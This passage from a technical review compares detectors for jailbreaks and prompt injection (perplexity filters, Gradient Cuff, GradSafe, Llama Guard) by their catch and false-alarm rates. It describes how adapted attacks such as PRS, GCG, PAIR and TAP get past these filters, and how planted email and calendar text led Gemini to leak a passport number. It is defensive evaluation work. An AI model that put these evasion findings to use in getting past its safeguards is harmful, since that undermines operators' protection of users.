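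This result does not prove that the jailbreaks had exactly the same form as benign prompts. NVIDIA's rule on length and perplexity can catch some such jailbreaks because they are long, but a role-play story does not have to be long.

There is also a general limit on what any such rule can achieve. Let $A(S)$ be the share of attacks whose scores fall in a set $S$, and $B(S)$ the same share for benign prompts. Whatever set of scores a detector flags,

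$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}\;\le\;\max_S\,\big|A(S)-B(S)\big|$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 1 if they do not overlap and 0 if they are identical. When they are identical, a detector that flags 1% of benign prompts also flags 1% of attacks, and no other threshold or classifier using the same score can do better.

The distance should be small for a fluent request, because its meaning makes it forbidden. Suppose a shop allows its chatbot to arrange returns but not refunds. "Please arrange a return" and "Please arrange a refund" both have 23 characters and no symbols. Their character entropies are 3.19 and 3.33 bits, and the forbidden request scores higher only because "return" repeats a letter. If the shop began allowing refunds, the correct label would change but the measurements would stay the same. The same applies when the request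 is placed inside a well-written story. A detector could learn the wording of a story that many attackers copy, but it would then be recognising a known text rather than an unusual one.

### Attackers who know about the filter

An attacker can search for a suffix that both works and has low perplexity. Jain and colleagues tested this in 2023 by adding low perplexity to GCG's objective and gradually increasing its weight. The attack's success rate fell quickly as the weight increased. At the highest weight before the attack became useless, almost all prompts passed the whole-prompt filter and about 20% passed the windowed one. But at that weight, the attack worked about as often as the same harmful requests with no suffix, some of which these models answered anyway.

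A further test with suffixes of three lengths was somewhat less reassuring. The attacks' average success rates were 32% to 52%, and 17% to 32% of the prompts passed the windowed filter. If passing the filter and succeeding were independent, 5% to 17% of prompts would do both. The true share may be lower, since the suffixes that pass are probably weaker.

Jain and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nature of text. An attacker can change each of an image's many pixels by a tiny amount, so a search can usually satisfy two aims at once. A token can only be replaced by another token, which may abruptly change both the suffix's effect and its perplexity. GCG already needs 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images. In computer vision, attackers have defeated detectors even without access to their weights, so a text filter that withstood such attacks would be a notable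 exception. Jain and colleagues left open whether filters are stronger for text or whether better search programs would defeat them.

### Attack success under a limit on improbable word pairs

Boreiko and colleagues revisited this question with stronger attacks and models that had more safety training. Their filter used counts of token pairs, with a threshold of 38,276, which gives a false positive rate of 0.1% on ordinary text. They ran five attack programs on 300 harmful requests against ten open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, then adapted each program to produce only text that passes the filter.

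Three of the programs are GCG, BEAST and the version of AutoDAN that uses a genetic algorithm. PAIR has one model rewrite a request until another complies. PRS puts the request into a ready-made template and improves a suffix by random changes, without gradients. The table shows average success rates over the ten models:

| Attack program | No filter | Filter, attack not adapted | Filter, attack adapted |
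|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(The 1% for GCG is the mean of the ten published results; the paper prints an average of 9%, apparently by mistake.)

The filter appears to work perfectly against PRS if the attacker ignores it, but hardly at all if the attacker adapts to it. Adapted PRS and GCG were also still more successful than the programs designed to write fluent text. PRS may succeed partly because it uses a template written by people, which the filter is unlikely to flag.

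Adapting PRS to the filter lowered its success rate from 82% to 63% on Llama 2 7B, but only from 97% to 96% on Llama 3.1 8B. A possible reason is that the suffixes for Llama 3.1 were more natural even before adaptation. About 4% of their token pairs never occur in the trillion tokens of reference text, compared with more than half for Llama 2. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that the newer model's safety training may have made it more resistant to gibberish. If so, such training pushes attackers towards more natural text even without a filter.

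The adapted suffixes were still far from ordinary prose. On Llama 2 7B, their median perplexity under the count-based model was 36,045, just below the threshold. Their perplexity under Llama 2 itself was 56,338, down from 784,487 before adaptation. They passed because the threshold has to be high enough to let through the strangest ordinary text, including code and rare names. The false positive rate an operator accepts therefore determines how unusual an attack can be without being flagged.

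A neural filter could have caught these suffixes, so the researchers also adapted PRS to filters based on Llama 2's own perplexity. They again chose thresholds that let 99.9% of ordinary text pass. On 50 requests, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against the count-based filter, the windowed neural filter and the whole-prompt neural filter, compared with 90% without a filter. With so few requests, the true success rate against the filters could be between about 48% and 75%.

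These results weaken the 2023 argument but don't refute it entirely, because the two studies used very different thresholds. The windowed filter of Jain and colleagues flagged almost 9% of ordinary instructions, while the neural filters here were set to flag about 0.1% of ordinary text. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened the count-based limit to reject 5% of eight-token windows of ordinary text, PRS reached a success rate of only about 25% on Llama 2 7B. A strict filter can therefore still weaken a strong attack, but it burdens ordinary users with many more false alarms, and the share of whole prompts flagged could be higher than 5%.

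The lenient limit lets adapted attacks in English through, but in some other languages it rejects many requests that contain no attack. The researchers translated the 300 harmful requests and counted how many the filter rejected. It rejected 0.3% in English, 29% in German, 38% in French, 52% in Polish and 69% in Finnish, but none in Chinese or Korean, perhaps because the tokenizer splits these scripts into many small pieces. The requests are harmful but plainly worded, so honest users writing in these languages might see similar rejection rates.

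### What matching prompts by perplexity measures

Alshaalan and Rodrigues's benchmark seems to offer more direct evidence that attacks can look ordinary. On their six models, whole-prompt perplexity distinguished attacks from benign prompts about as well as chance (AUROC 0.46 to 0.51). But they say this follows from matching the benign prompts to three kinds of fluent attack.

The choice of benign prompts can greatly change the measured false positive rate, even when the detector and the attacks stay the same. In an invented example, a service receives 10,000 benign prompts and 100 attacks, and 1,000 of the benign prompts and 80 of the attacks have a perplexity above 50. A detector that flags everything above 50 has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. If a researcher then builds a matched test set by picking 100 of the benign prompts so that 80 of them are also above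 50, the true positive rate stays at 80% but the false positive rate rises to 80%.

The benchmark measures how a detector performs on the benign prompts that are hardest for perplexity. It does not measure how common these prompts are in ordinary traffic, where whole-prompt perplexity might do considerably better. But the researchers found 1,012 of them for each model in two public datasets, so a perplexity in the range of these attacks does not prove that a prompt is an attack.

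The near-chance average may also hide differences between attack programs. GCG and AutoDAN-HGA supplied 400 of the 1,012 attacks but were not part of the matching. In other studies, GCG prompts score above nearly all benign prompts. If they did so here, and the three matched kinds scored at chance, the AutoDAN-HGA prompts would have to score below nearly all benign prompts for the average to be near 0.5. Such prompts would be unusually predictable, and a filter with only an upper threshold would miss them.

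Windowed perplexity did much better than chance on the same test. Many of the fluent suffixes therefore have ordinary average perplexity but contain improbable stretches. These stretches are traces of the search that produced the suffixes, but using them for detection meant accepting high false positive rates. The benchmark does not include human-written jailbreaks, which need not contain such traces.

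### Injected instructions in Gemini

Shi and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on instructions planted in emails and calendar entries that Google's Gemini reads for a user. The planted text is meant to make the model send private information, such as a passport number, to the attacker. Three automated attacks generated this text. Beam Search adds a suffix of seemingly random tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP use language models to write and revise instructions in normal prose.

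The results on early versions of Gemini 1.5 followed this difference. With the false positive rate set to at most 1%, the filter detected 75% of the Beam Search texts on the Flash model and 68.75% on the larger Pro model. It detected none of the Actor Critic texts on either model and none of the TAP texts on Pro. The Beam Search percentages would fit 12 and 11 detections out of 16, so they are probably rough estimates. In a separate comparison of window lengths, windows of 20 tokens worked best, with 90.5% detected at a false positive rate of 1%.

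On Gemini 2.0, the researchers measured how often the best text from each attack both passed the filter and obtained the passport number. They ran the attacks once without the filter in place and once with it, so that the attacks could adapt:

| Attack | No defence | Filter, attack not adapted | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
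| TAP | 100.0% | 99.8% | 62.4% |

Beam Search had a success rate of 97.8% even though the filter had caught most of its texts on the earlier model. Both results are possible because an attacker needs only one text that works. If a filter has a 75% chance of catching each text, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 16 passes is 99%. Detection rates averaged over many attacks can therefore greatly overstate the protection against an attacker who can try several texts and keep the best.

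Beam Search and TAP succeeded less often after adaptation. Shi and colleagues suspect that the filter gave the search programs a poor signal to follow without making the system safer. An attacker could still use the unadapted texts, so the higher figure in each row is the better measure of risk. Both Gemini versions are now old, and the researchers found that defence results on 1.5 often did not carry over to 2.0, so an operator would have to repeat the test on a current model.

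### Whether a filter helps anyway

A defence can be worth having even if a determined attacker can get past it. Jain and colleagues argue that attackers have limited computation, so a defence that greatly increases the computation an attack needs is valuable. They also consider it unrealistic to assume that attackers know every detail of a closed service's filter. Boreiko and colleagues reply that a filter that only makes the search take more computation gives a false sense of security, since the same attacks succeed once someone runs the longer search.

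In their measurements, the median PRS attack on Llama 2 7B took 1.5 times as much computation with the count-based filter as without a filter, and 6.8 times as much with the windowed neural filter. On a processor that performs 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, the attack would take about 6 minutes without a filter, 9 with the count-based filter and 39 with the neural one. Such a delay might discourage a casual user but hardly a criminal group. The attacker also needs to do the computation only once if the result can be reused. Attacks developed against Llama 2 under these limits often worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o too, even when the limits made them much less successful on Llama 2 itself. For Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences, Shi and colleagues put the cost of a highly successful text at under $10.

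The benefit is much clearer against people who copy published suffixes or run an attack program with its default settings. The count-based filter reduced the success of unadapted PRS from 89% to zero while rejecting about one ordinary English text in a thousand. How much this matters depends on how many attackers do this, which tests with adapted attacks cannot measure.

A filter might also push attackers towards weaker methods. On the ten open-weight models, the programs that write fluent text succeeded only 10% to 22% of the time on average, so attackers who switched from PRS to one of them would succeed much less often. On Gemini 2.0, however, a filter that stopped only Beam Search would have left attackers with TAP, which was at least as successful and needed far fewer queries. In the calendar test without defences, TAP reached 100% success after 4,320 queries, while Beam Search needed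 125,188 to reach 98.6%.

To settle the matter for a particular service, its operator would need to compare the success of the best attack with and without the filter, at the same attacker budget and a false positive rate that users can tolerate. The comparison should include human-written jailbreaks and attacks transferred from other models, which an attacker is free to use. If the filter lowers the success of GCG but not of the best available attack, it offers little protection against a capable attacker. The operator would also need a sample of real attack attempts, collected without relying on the filter so that it includes fluent ones. A simple filter could stop most copied suffixes but would stop almost no stories written in plain English, so its value depends on how common each is among real attempts.

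## How the detectors compare at equal false positive rates, and what a cheap first stage saves

A filter that misses fluent attacks may still be the better choice if the alternatives flag more benign prompts or need far more compute. A fair comparison sets each detector's threshold to flag the same share of the same benign prompts, then counts the attacks each one catches. Hu, Chen and Ho came close to this in their 2024 tests of Gradient Cuff, the detector that generates up to 110 replies to see how small changes to a prompt affect the model's refusals.

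### Gradient Cuff, perplexity and a guard at about 5%

The researchers turned 100 AdvBench requests into attacks in six ways. They ran four search programs (GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP), encoded the requests in Base64, and translated them into German, French, Swedish and Chinese. For benign prompts, they used questions people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. They kept 100 of these for the test and used the rest to set Gradient Cuff's threshold, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. They aimed for the same rate with a perplexity filter that used the target model's own token probabilities. They could not tune Llama Guard 2 to this rate because its decision rule is fixed.

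| | Llama 2: perplexity | Llama 2: Gradient Cuff | Llama 2: Llama Guard 2 | Vicuna: perplexity | Vicuna: Gradient Cuff | Vicuna: Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 98.8% | 86% | 100% | 89.2% | 73% |
| AutoDAN | 82.6% | 84.2% | 96% | 1.4% | 49.2% | 83% |
| PAIR | 73.6% | 77.0% | 78% | 24.4% | 69.4% | 73% |
| TAP | 92.2% | 95.0% | 94% | 18.0% | 57.0% | 88% |
| Base64 | 4.0% | 80.2% | 4% | 43.0% | 100% | 49% |
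| Translation | 86.8% | 94.6% | 98% | 53.6% | 81.1% | 97.5% |
| Average | 73.2% | 88.3% | 76.0% | 40.1% | 74.3% | 77.3% |
| Benign prompts refused | 5.2% | 2.2% | 4.0% | 5.8% | 3.4% | 4.0% |

These percentages include refusals by the target model. Vicuna refuses 23% of the attacks without any detector, so the perplexity filter adds only 17 percentage points and Gradient Cuff adds 51. Llama 2 refuses far more attacks by itself, which probably explains why a perplexity filter seems to catch 92% of the fluent TAP prompts with Llama 2 but only 18% with Vicuna.

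On Llama 2, Gradient Cuff's average is 15 points higher than perplexity's, but almost 13 of those points come from Base64. Without Base64, the averages are 87% for perplexity, 90% for Gradient Cuff and 90% for Llama Guard 2. On Vicuna, the same averages are 39%, 69% and 83%. Gradient Cuff therefore adds little on Llama 2, which has stronger safety training, except on Base64, which a count of characters per token almost always detects. On Vicuna it adds a great deal, mainly on fluent attacks, but Llama Guard 2 adds more. Perplexity is still the best of the three on GCG suffixes.

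The false positive rates in the table are uncertain because each was measured on only 100 benign prompts. If a detector flags 5 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is 1.6% to 11.3%. If it flags 2, the interval is 0.2% to 7.0%. Hu, Chen and Ho averaged five runs with different random seeds, but each run used the same 100 prompts, so averaging does not narrow these intervals much. The true rates for perplexity, measured at 5.2%, and Gradient Cuff, measured at 2.2%, may therefore be equal. An 80% chance of telling a rate of 2% from one of 5% would require about 600 benign prompts for each detector.

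The benign prompts were also easier than ordinary traffic because the researchers removed toxic messages, anything that was not an instruction, and queries with a length below 20. Perplexity is least reliable on very short messages, so the filter might do worse on real users' messages.

A false positive rate of 5% is too high for most services, and Gradient Cuff loses much of its advantage at lower rates. When Hu, Chen and Ho aimed for 1%, the average refusal rate fell from 88% to 80% on Llama 2 and from 74% to 54% on Vicuna. They don't report results for perplexity at 1%.

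Searching replies for refusal phrases also exaggerates the harm at stake, because it counts any reply without a phrase such as "I cannot" as a successful attack, even if the reply is useless. On undefended Vicuna, 77% of attacks succeeded by the phrase search but only 46% when GPT-4 judged the replies. Perplexity reduced the 46% to 32%, and Gradient Cuff reduced it to 13%. On Llama 2, the success rate was 16% without a defence, 4.6% with perplexity and 2.8% with Gradient Cuff. An operator who chose Gradient Cuff over perplexity for Llama 2 would generate up to 110 replies per prompt to stop about another 2% of attacks.

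Tests on two models from 2024 were narrower but showed the same pattern. On Qwen2-7B with perplexity detection, 100% of the GCG prompts copied from Vicuna and 3% of the Base64 prompts were refused. With Gradient Cuff, the refusal rates were 97% and 100%, respectively.

### Attackers who adapt to Gradient Cuff

The same paper includes attacks adapted to the detector. In the adapted PAIR and TAP, the program that writes the prompts receives a refusal whenever Gradient Cuff rejects a prompt, and then tries again. The adapted GCG looks for a suffix that keeps working after small random changes to the prompt, because such a suffix should produce a flatter refusal loss.

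| | Llama 2, original attack | Llama 2, adapted | Vicuna, original attack | Vicuna, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 77.0% | 77.8% | 69.4% | 35.6% |
| TAP | 95.0% | 89.8% | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| GCG | 98.8% | 98.6% | 89.2% | 88.0% |

Gradient Cuff withstood the adapted GCG attack, which needs the model's weights and knowledge of the detector. The attack reduced the median slope on Vicuna from 876 to 636, still well above the detection threshold of 131. Adapted PAIR, which needs only the system's replies, cut the refusal rate on Vicuna by almost half. Gradient Cuff still did better than the perplexity filter, since the ratio stated in the paper implies that only about 20% of adapted PAIR prompts on Vicuna were refused with that filter. But an attacker who rewrites rejected prompts gets past Gradient Cuff most of the time on that model.

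### GradSafe against guards and moderation services

Xie and colleagues tested GradSafe, which compares a prompt's gradients with those of known unsafe prompts, on the real user messages in ToxicChat and on XSTest. XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, and is designed to reveal models that mistake safe prompts for unsafe ones. They compared GradSafe with three moderation services, the first Llama Guard, and GPT-4 and Llama 2, both instructed to answer "safe" or "unsafe".

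The paper reports precision and recall but no false positive rates. For XSTest, we can calculate them. GradSafe's recall of 95% means it caught 190 of the 200 unsafe prompts. Its precision of 85.6% means it flagged 190/0.856 = 222 prompts in total, so 32 of the 250 safe prompts were false alarms, a false positive rate of 12.8%. For ToxicChat, the same method gives the number of false alarms per 100 toxic prompts in the data.

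| Detector | XSTest: unsafe prompts caught | XSTest: safe prompts flagged (derived) | ToxicChat: toxic prompts caught | ToxicChat: false alarms per 100 toxic prompts (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 43.0% | 4.8% | 14.5% | 3 |
| Perspective API | 33.0% | 5.2% | 14.8% | 9 |
| Azure API | 70.0% | 27.2% | 63.4% | 50 |
| GPT-4 | 97.0% | 10.8% | 83.1% | 92 |
| Llama 2, asked for a verdict | 99.0% | 76.4% | 82.2% | 259 |
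| Llama Guard | 82.5% | 15.2% | 39.6% | 14 |
| GradSafe | 95.0% | 12.8% | 66.7% | 22 |

On XSTest, GradSafe caught more unsafe prompts than Llama Guard and raised slightly fewer false alarms, so it is better there even without adjusting thresholds. On ToxicChat, it caught more unsafe prompts but also raised more false alarms. Its area under the precision–recall curve, which covers all thresholds, was still higher on ToxicChat (0.755 versus 0.635).

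The last three rows of the table are the best evidence for gradients, because all three detectors use Llama 2 7B or a version of it. When asked for a verdict, Llama 2 flagged three quarters of the safe prompts on XSTest. GradSafe, which reads the model's gradients, flagged about an eighth of them, and its recall was only 4 points lower. Part of the improvement may come from having a score with a threshold, since Xie and colleagues used only Llama 2's "safe" or "unsafe" answer, not its probability. GPT-4, a much larger model, did slightly better than GradSafe on XSTest without gradients, but it raised four times as many false alarms on ToxicChat.

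GradSafe's lead over Llama Guard also depends on which gradient slices and reference prompts an operator uses. When Xie and colleagues compared whole gradients instead of the selected slices, the area on ToxicChat fell to 0.633, no better than Llama Guard's. On XSTest, they drew two unsafe reference prompts at random from a pool of ten, and repeated this ten times. The area averaged 0.911 with a standard deviation of 0.042, compared with 0.936 for their default pair and 0.889 for Llama Guard, so an unlucky pair would eliminate the lead. With all ten prompts as references, the area was 0.932, so a few more examples make the method more dependable. The version of GradSafe that learns a weight for each slice needs less labelled data than Llama Guard. With 20% of ToxicChat's training data, it performed about as well as Llama Guard after further training on all of it.

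These results cannot rank GradSafe against a perplexity filter, which flags unusual text. The positives in both collections are harmful messages, mostly in ordinary language, so a perplexity filter would catch few of them. It would probably also pass most of XSTest's safe prompts, which are short, plain sentences, and so have a lower false positive rate than GradSafe. Testing on harmless requests with GCG suffixes attached could reverse both results. GradSafe's false positive rate varies just as much with the choice of prompts, since it flagged hardly any ordinary AlpacaEval instructions.

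Both collections also contain only single prompts, so they do not cover the Crescendo attacks that defeated GradSafe's message-by-message checks in the 2026 tests by Sheta and colleagues.

### Gradients added to an otherwise identical detector

Gradient Cuff and GradSafe differ from their competitors in many ways, but Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, built a detector that can run with or without gradients. It protects text classifiers rather than chatbots. For example, an attacker might replace "awful" with "terrible" in a film review so that a classifier mislabels it.

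The detector picks the 20 words that seem most important to the classifier's decision. It masks each one in turn and measures how much the classifier's internal representation of the whole text changes. A small neural network then uses this series of measurements and the importance scores to label the text as benign or adversarial. Tuck and Verma ranked the words in four ways: by gradients, by attention (how strongly the classifier draws on each word), by a product of the two, or at random.

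They tested each version on 18 combinations of three datasets, three attack programs and two classifiers, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. BERT-Attack and TextFooler replace words, while DeepWordBug changes characters. The averages of their published accuracies are:

| Ranking of words | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug | All 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 71% | 78% | 83% | 78% |
| Attention | 73% | 79% | 85% | 79% |
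| Gradients and attention | 80% | 85% | 89% | 85% |
| Gradients | 83% | 89% | 93% | 89% |

Gradients raise the accuracy by 11 points over random choice, while attention raises it by less than 2. If the test sets contain equal numbers of benign and adversarial texts, as the training sets do, gradients lower the sum of the false positive rate and the miss rate from about 45% to 23%, which is still high. Tuck and Verma do not report false positive rates separately, so their experiment does not show how much gradients help when that rate is low.

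Better ranking may not be the cause of the improvement. Masking moved the representation of adversarial texts 1.93 times as far as that of benign texts when the words were chosen by gradient, and 1.88 times as far when they were chosen at random. The gradient version also gives the neural network 20 different importance scores, which may be informative in themselves, whereas the random version gives every chosen word a score of 1.

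Results in an extended version of the paper support this explanation. Tuck and Verma checked how well each method placed the altered words at the top of its ranking. For the two programs that replace words, better ranking correlated with higher accuracy (0.52 and 0.66). DeepWordBug showed no such relation (−0.10), yet gradients still improved accuracy by about 10 points. Testing a version that ranked words by gradients but withheld the gradient values would separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of the values.

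The detector needs one backward pass and 20 additional forward passes per text, although masking 5 words gave 98% of the performance of masking 50. Like several text statistics, it transfers poorly to some new attacks. After training on DeepWordBug, it had an F1 of 0.94 on that attack but only 0.65 on BERT-Attack.

### A running sum in front of Llama Guard

An operator can save compute by running a lightweight detector on every prompt and sending only the suspicious ones to a more accurate model that needs more compute. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this with Llama Guard as the second model. Their first stage is a running sum of next-token entropy, calculated from probabilities that the target model computes anyway. If the sum stays below a threshold, the system treats the prompt as benign and doesn't send it to Llama Guard.

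The evaluation used a stream of 17,297 prompts, with 724 harmful requests carrying optimised suffixes and 16,573 benign prompts. The benign prompts were chosen to have perplexities about three times as high as those of the attacks. The table shows two versions of Llama Guard, alone and behind different first stages. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the published precision and recall, which are given to only two decimal places.

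| Arrangement | Guard calls spared | Precision | Recall | F1 | Attacks caught (derived) | Benign prompts flagged (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 alone | 0% | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 615 | 184 (1.1%) |
| After windowed perplexity | 18.2% | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 601 | 169 (1.0%) |
| After the running sum | 42.2% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 594 | 139 (0.8%) |
| Llama Guard 2 alone | 0% | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 485 | 114 (0.7%) |
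| After windowed perplexity | 13.5% | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 478 | 112 (0.7%) |
| After the running sum | 33.8% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 471 | 110 (0.7%) |

The first row shows what a larger model adds. In a smaller test with 724 attacks and equally unusual benign prompts, the running sum alone caught 84% of attacks at a false positive rate of 18%, while Llama Guard 1 caught 85% at about 1.1%. Llama Guard had an advantage because every attack contained a plainly harmful request, which a guard can recognise whatever suffix follows. However, some of the suffixes came from a search for text that would also fool Llama Guard.

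Llama Guard 1 took 0.55 seconds per prompt on an H100 processor, or about 2 hours and 40 minutes for the stream. The first stage avoided 42.2% of the calls to it, which saved 67 minutes. Windowed perplexity saved less than half as much, and whole-prompt perplexity avoided only 8 calls.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose their headline savings as the highest among all thresholds whose F1 rounded to the best value. At the thresholds with the highest unrounded F1, the savings were 22.3% for Llama Guard 1 and 16.7% for Llama Guard 2. They also appear to have chosen the thresholds on the same stream they used to measure the savings, so the savings on new traffic will probably be somewhat lower.

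### What the first stage loses

If the first stage passes an attack as benign, the attack goes straight to the target model and no later check can catch it. Adding the first stage to Llama Guard 1 lowered recall from 0.85 to 0.82, or about 22 more missed attacks. F1 still rose, because the first stage also removed about 45 of the guard's false alarms. Recall is therefore a better measure than F1 for an operator who cares more about missed attacks than false alarms.

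The loss was small because the first stage still sent about 56% of the benign prompts to the guard, and because all the attacks had optimised suffixes, which the running sum can detect. A plainly worded harmful request has no such suffix, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues say that ordinary and malicious requests have similar entropies. If the first stage sent plain harmful requests to the guard at the same rate as these benign prompts, 44% would never reach it. A guard that catches 85% of such requests it receives would then catch about 48% of the total. Human-written jailbreaks would pose the same problem. A first stage that looks for odd text is therefore a poor way to choose which prompts to send to a guard that mainly judges content.

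The assumed share of attacks has a similar weakness. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose 4.2% because toxic and unsafe messages make up 3% to 10% of large collections of real conversations, but few toxic messages contain an optimised suffix. If most of the 4.2% were plain toxic messages, the loss of recall could be far greater than 3 points. For optimised suffixes alone, 4.2% would probably be much too high for an ordinary service.

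The first stage saves more computation per additional missed attack when suffix attacks are rarer. In the stream, adding it led to one more missed attack for roughly every 330 Llama Guard 1 calls saved, or 3 minutes of computation. If only one prompt in a thousand were an attack and all the error rates stayed the same, there would be one more missed attack for roughly every 15,000 calls saved, or over 2 hours of computation. Precision would be low either way, at 7% for the guard alone and 9% with the first stage.

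The savings also depend on the relative cost of the two stages. If the first stage takes $c_1$ seconds per prompt, the guard takes $c_2$, and the guard is spared a share $s$ of its calls, the time saved per prompt is

$$s\,c_2-c_1$$

The running sum takes almost no time, so the operator saves 0.42 × 0.55, or 0.23 seconds per prompt. An operator who cannot get the target's token probabilities has to run a separate small model. NVIDIA's perplexity check took 115 milliseconds on a GPU, which would use up half of the saving. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* measured Llama Guard 3 8B at 63 milliseconds, and with a guard that fast, the separate first stage would take more time than it saved. As guards get faster, a first stage remains worthwhile only if it adds almost no time.

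### Combining detectors to catch more

With a first stage of this kind, the system flags a prompt only if both detectors do, so adding the stage can't increase the number of attacks caught. An operator can instead reject a prompt if either detector flags it. This catches more attacks, but the false positive rate can be as high as the sum of the two detectors' rates.

Such a combination suits detectors that miss different attacks. In Hu, Chen and Ho's tests, Llama Guard 2 did poorly on Base64 and well on most other attacks. If a characters-per-token filter had caught every Base64 prompt, the combined average with Llama Guard 2 would have been 92% on Llama 2 and 86% on Vicuna, compared with 88% and 74% for Gradient Cuff alone. The combined figures are calculated from the published table, and nobody seems to have tested the combination. Judging by Zychlinski and Kainan's results, the filter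 might flag around 0.8% of benign English prompts, and a larger share of prompts in code or other languages.

A trained network can also combine several signals. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses three versions of Llama 3 8B. The first rejects a prompt if the entropy of its first predicted token is too high. The second is trained to label its answers as sure or unsure. The third removes the dominant direction from the model's internal representation of the prompt, on the theory that attacks exploit it. A small network then uses 31 features, including text statistics, entropies and measures of certainty, to either pick one version or weight the predictions of all three.

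Abouzaid and colleagues report that the combination outperforms each single method and lowers attack success by up to 51% compared with existing detectors on collections of prompt injections and jailbreaks. NeMoGuard, a specialised detector, did better on the DAN jailbreaks, which it had been trained on. The 51% is the best case, and attack success rates do not measure how many benign prompts a system rejects. Five of the 31 features identify the dataset, and the entropy threshold also varies by dataset, from 1.62 to 2.04. An operator whose traffic mixes many subjects may not have that information. Running three versions of an 8-billion-parameter model also takes a lot of compute for a first stage.

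Even a simple detector's results can vary widely with the test data. On one collection, Alshaalan and Rodrigues's running sum scored an F1 of 0.82, and SPD, a detector trained on labelled examples, scored 0.78. On SPD's own data, the scores were 0.98 and 0.90. The running sum scored higher on both, but changing the collection affected the scores more than changing the detector did.

### Error rates side by side

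Companies now release classifiers for practical use with reported false positive rates of about 1% or less on some kinds of benign input. Prompt Guard 2, for example, flagged at most 0.6% of the tool outputs in Liu's tests. A classifier's rate can be much higher on other inputs. Llama Guard 1 flagged about 1.1% of the benign prompts in Alshaalan and Rodrigues's stream but 15.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

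The table below therefore gives each test a letter, and only rows with the same letter are comparable. Test A is Zychlinski and Kainan's set of encoded prompts, and B is Alon and Kamfonas's set of GCG prompts. Test C comes from Hu, Chen and Ho, with the Llama 2 result listed before the Vicuna result, and its true positive rates include the models' own refusals. Test D comes from Alshaalan and Rodrigues, who used a smaller benign sample for the running sum alone than for the other two arrangements. Test E is XSTest, as Xie and colleagues used it, and F is Tuck and Verma's test of text classifiers. An asterisk marks a rate derived from other published figures.

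| Test | Method | Access | Cost per prompt | Attacks tested | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Characters per token (GPT-4o tokenizer) | Tokenizer | Almost none | Five encodings, mostly of harmless prompts | Over 99%* | 0.8%* |
| B | Perplexity above 400 | Small separate model | One pass of GPT-2 | GCG | 98–100%* | About 1%* |
| C | Perplexity | Target's token probabilities | 0.03 s | Six kinds | 73%, 40% | 5.2%, 5.8% |
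| C | Gradient Cuff | Target's embeddings and replies | About 4 s | Six kinds | 88%, 74% | 2.2%, 3.4% |
| C | Llama Guard 2 | Text | One call to a second model | Six kinds | 76%, 77% | 4.0%, 4.0% |
| D | Running sum | Target's token probabilities | Almost none | Optimised suffixes | 84% | 18% |
| D | Llama Guard 1 | Text | 0.55 s | Optimised suffixes | 85% | 1.1%* |
| D | Running sum, then Llama Guard 1 | Text and target's token probabilities | 0.32 s on average* | Optimised suffixes | 82% | 0.8%* |
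| E | GradSafe | Target's gradients | Forward and backward pass | Unsafe requests | 95% | 12.8%* |
| E | Llama Guard 1 | Text | One call to a second model | Unsafe requests | 82.5% | 15.2%* |
| F | GPS with gradients | Classifier's gradients and activations | One backward and about 20 forward passes | Altered words and characters | Only accuracy published (89%) | Not published |
| F | GPS with random words | Classifier's activations | About 20 forward passes | Altered words and characters | Only accuracy published (78%) | Not published |
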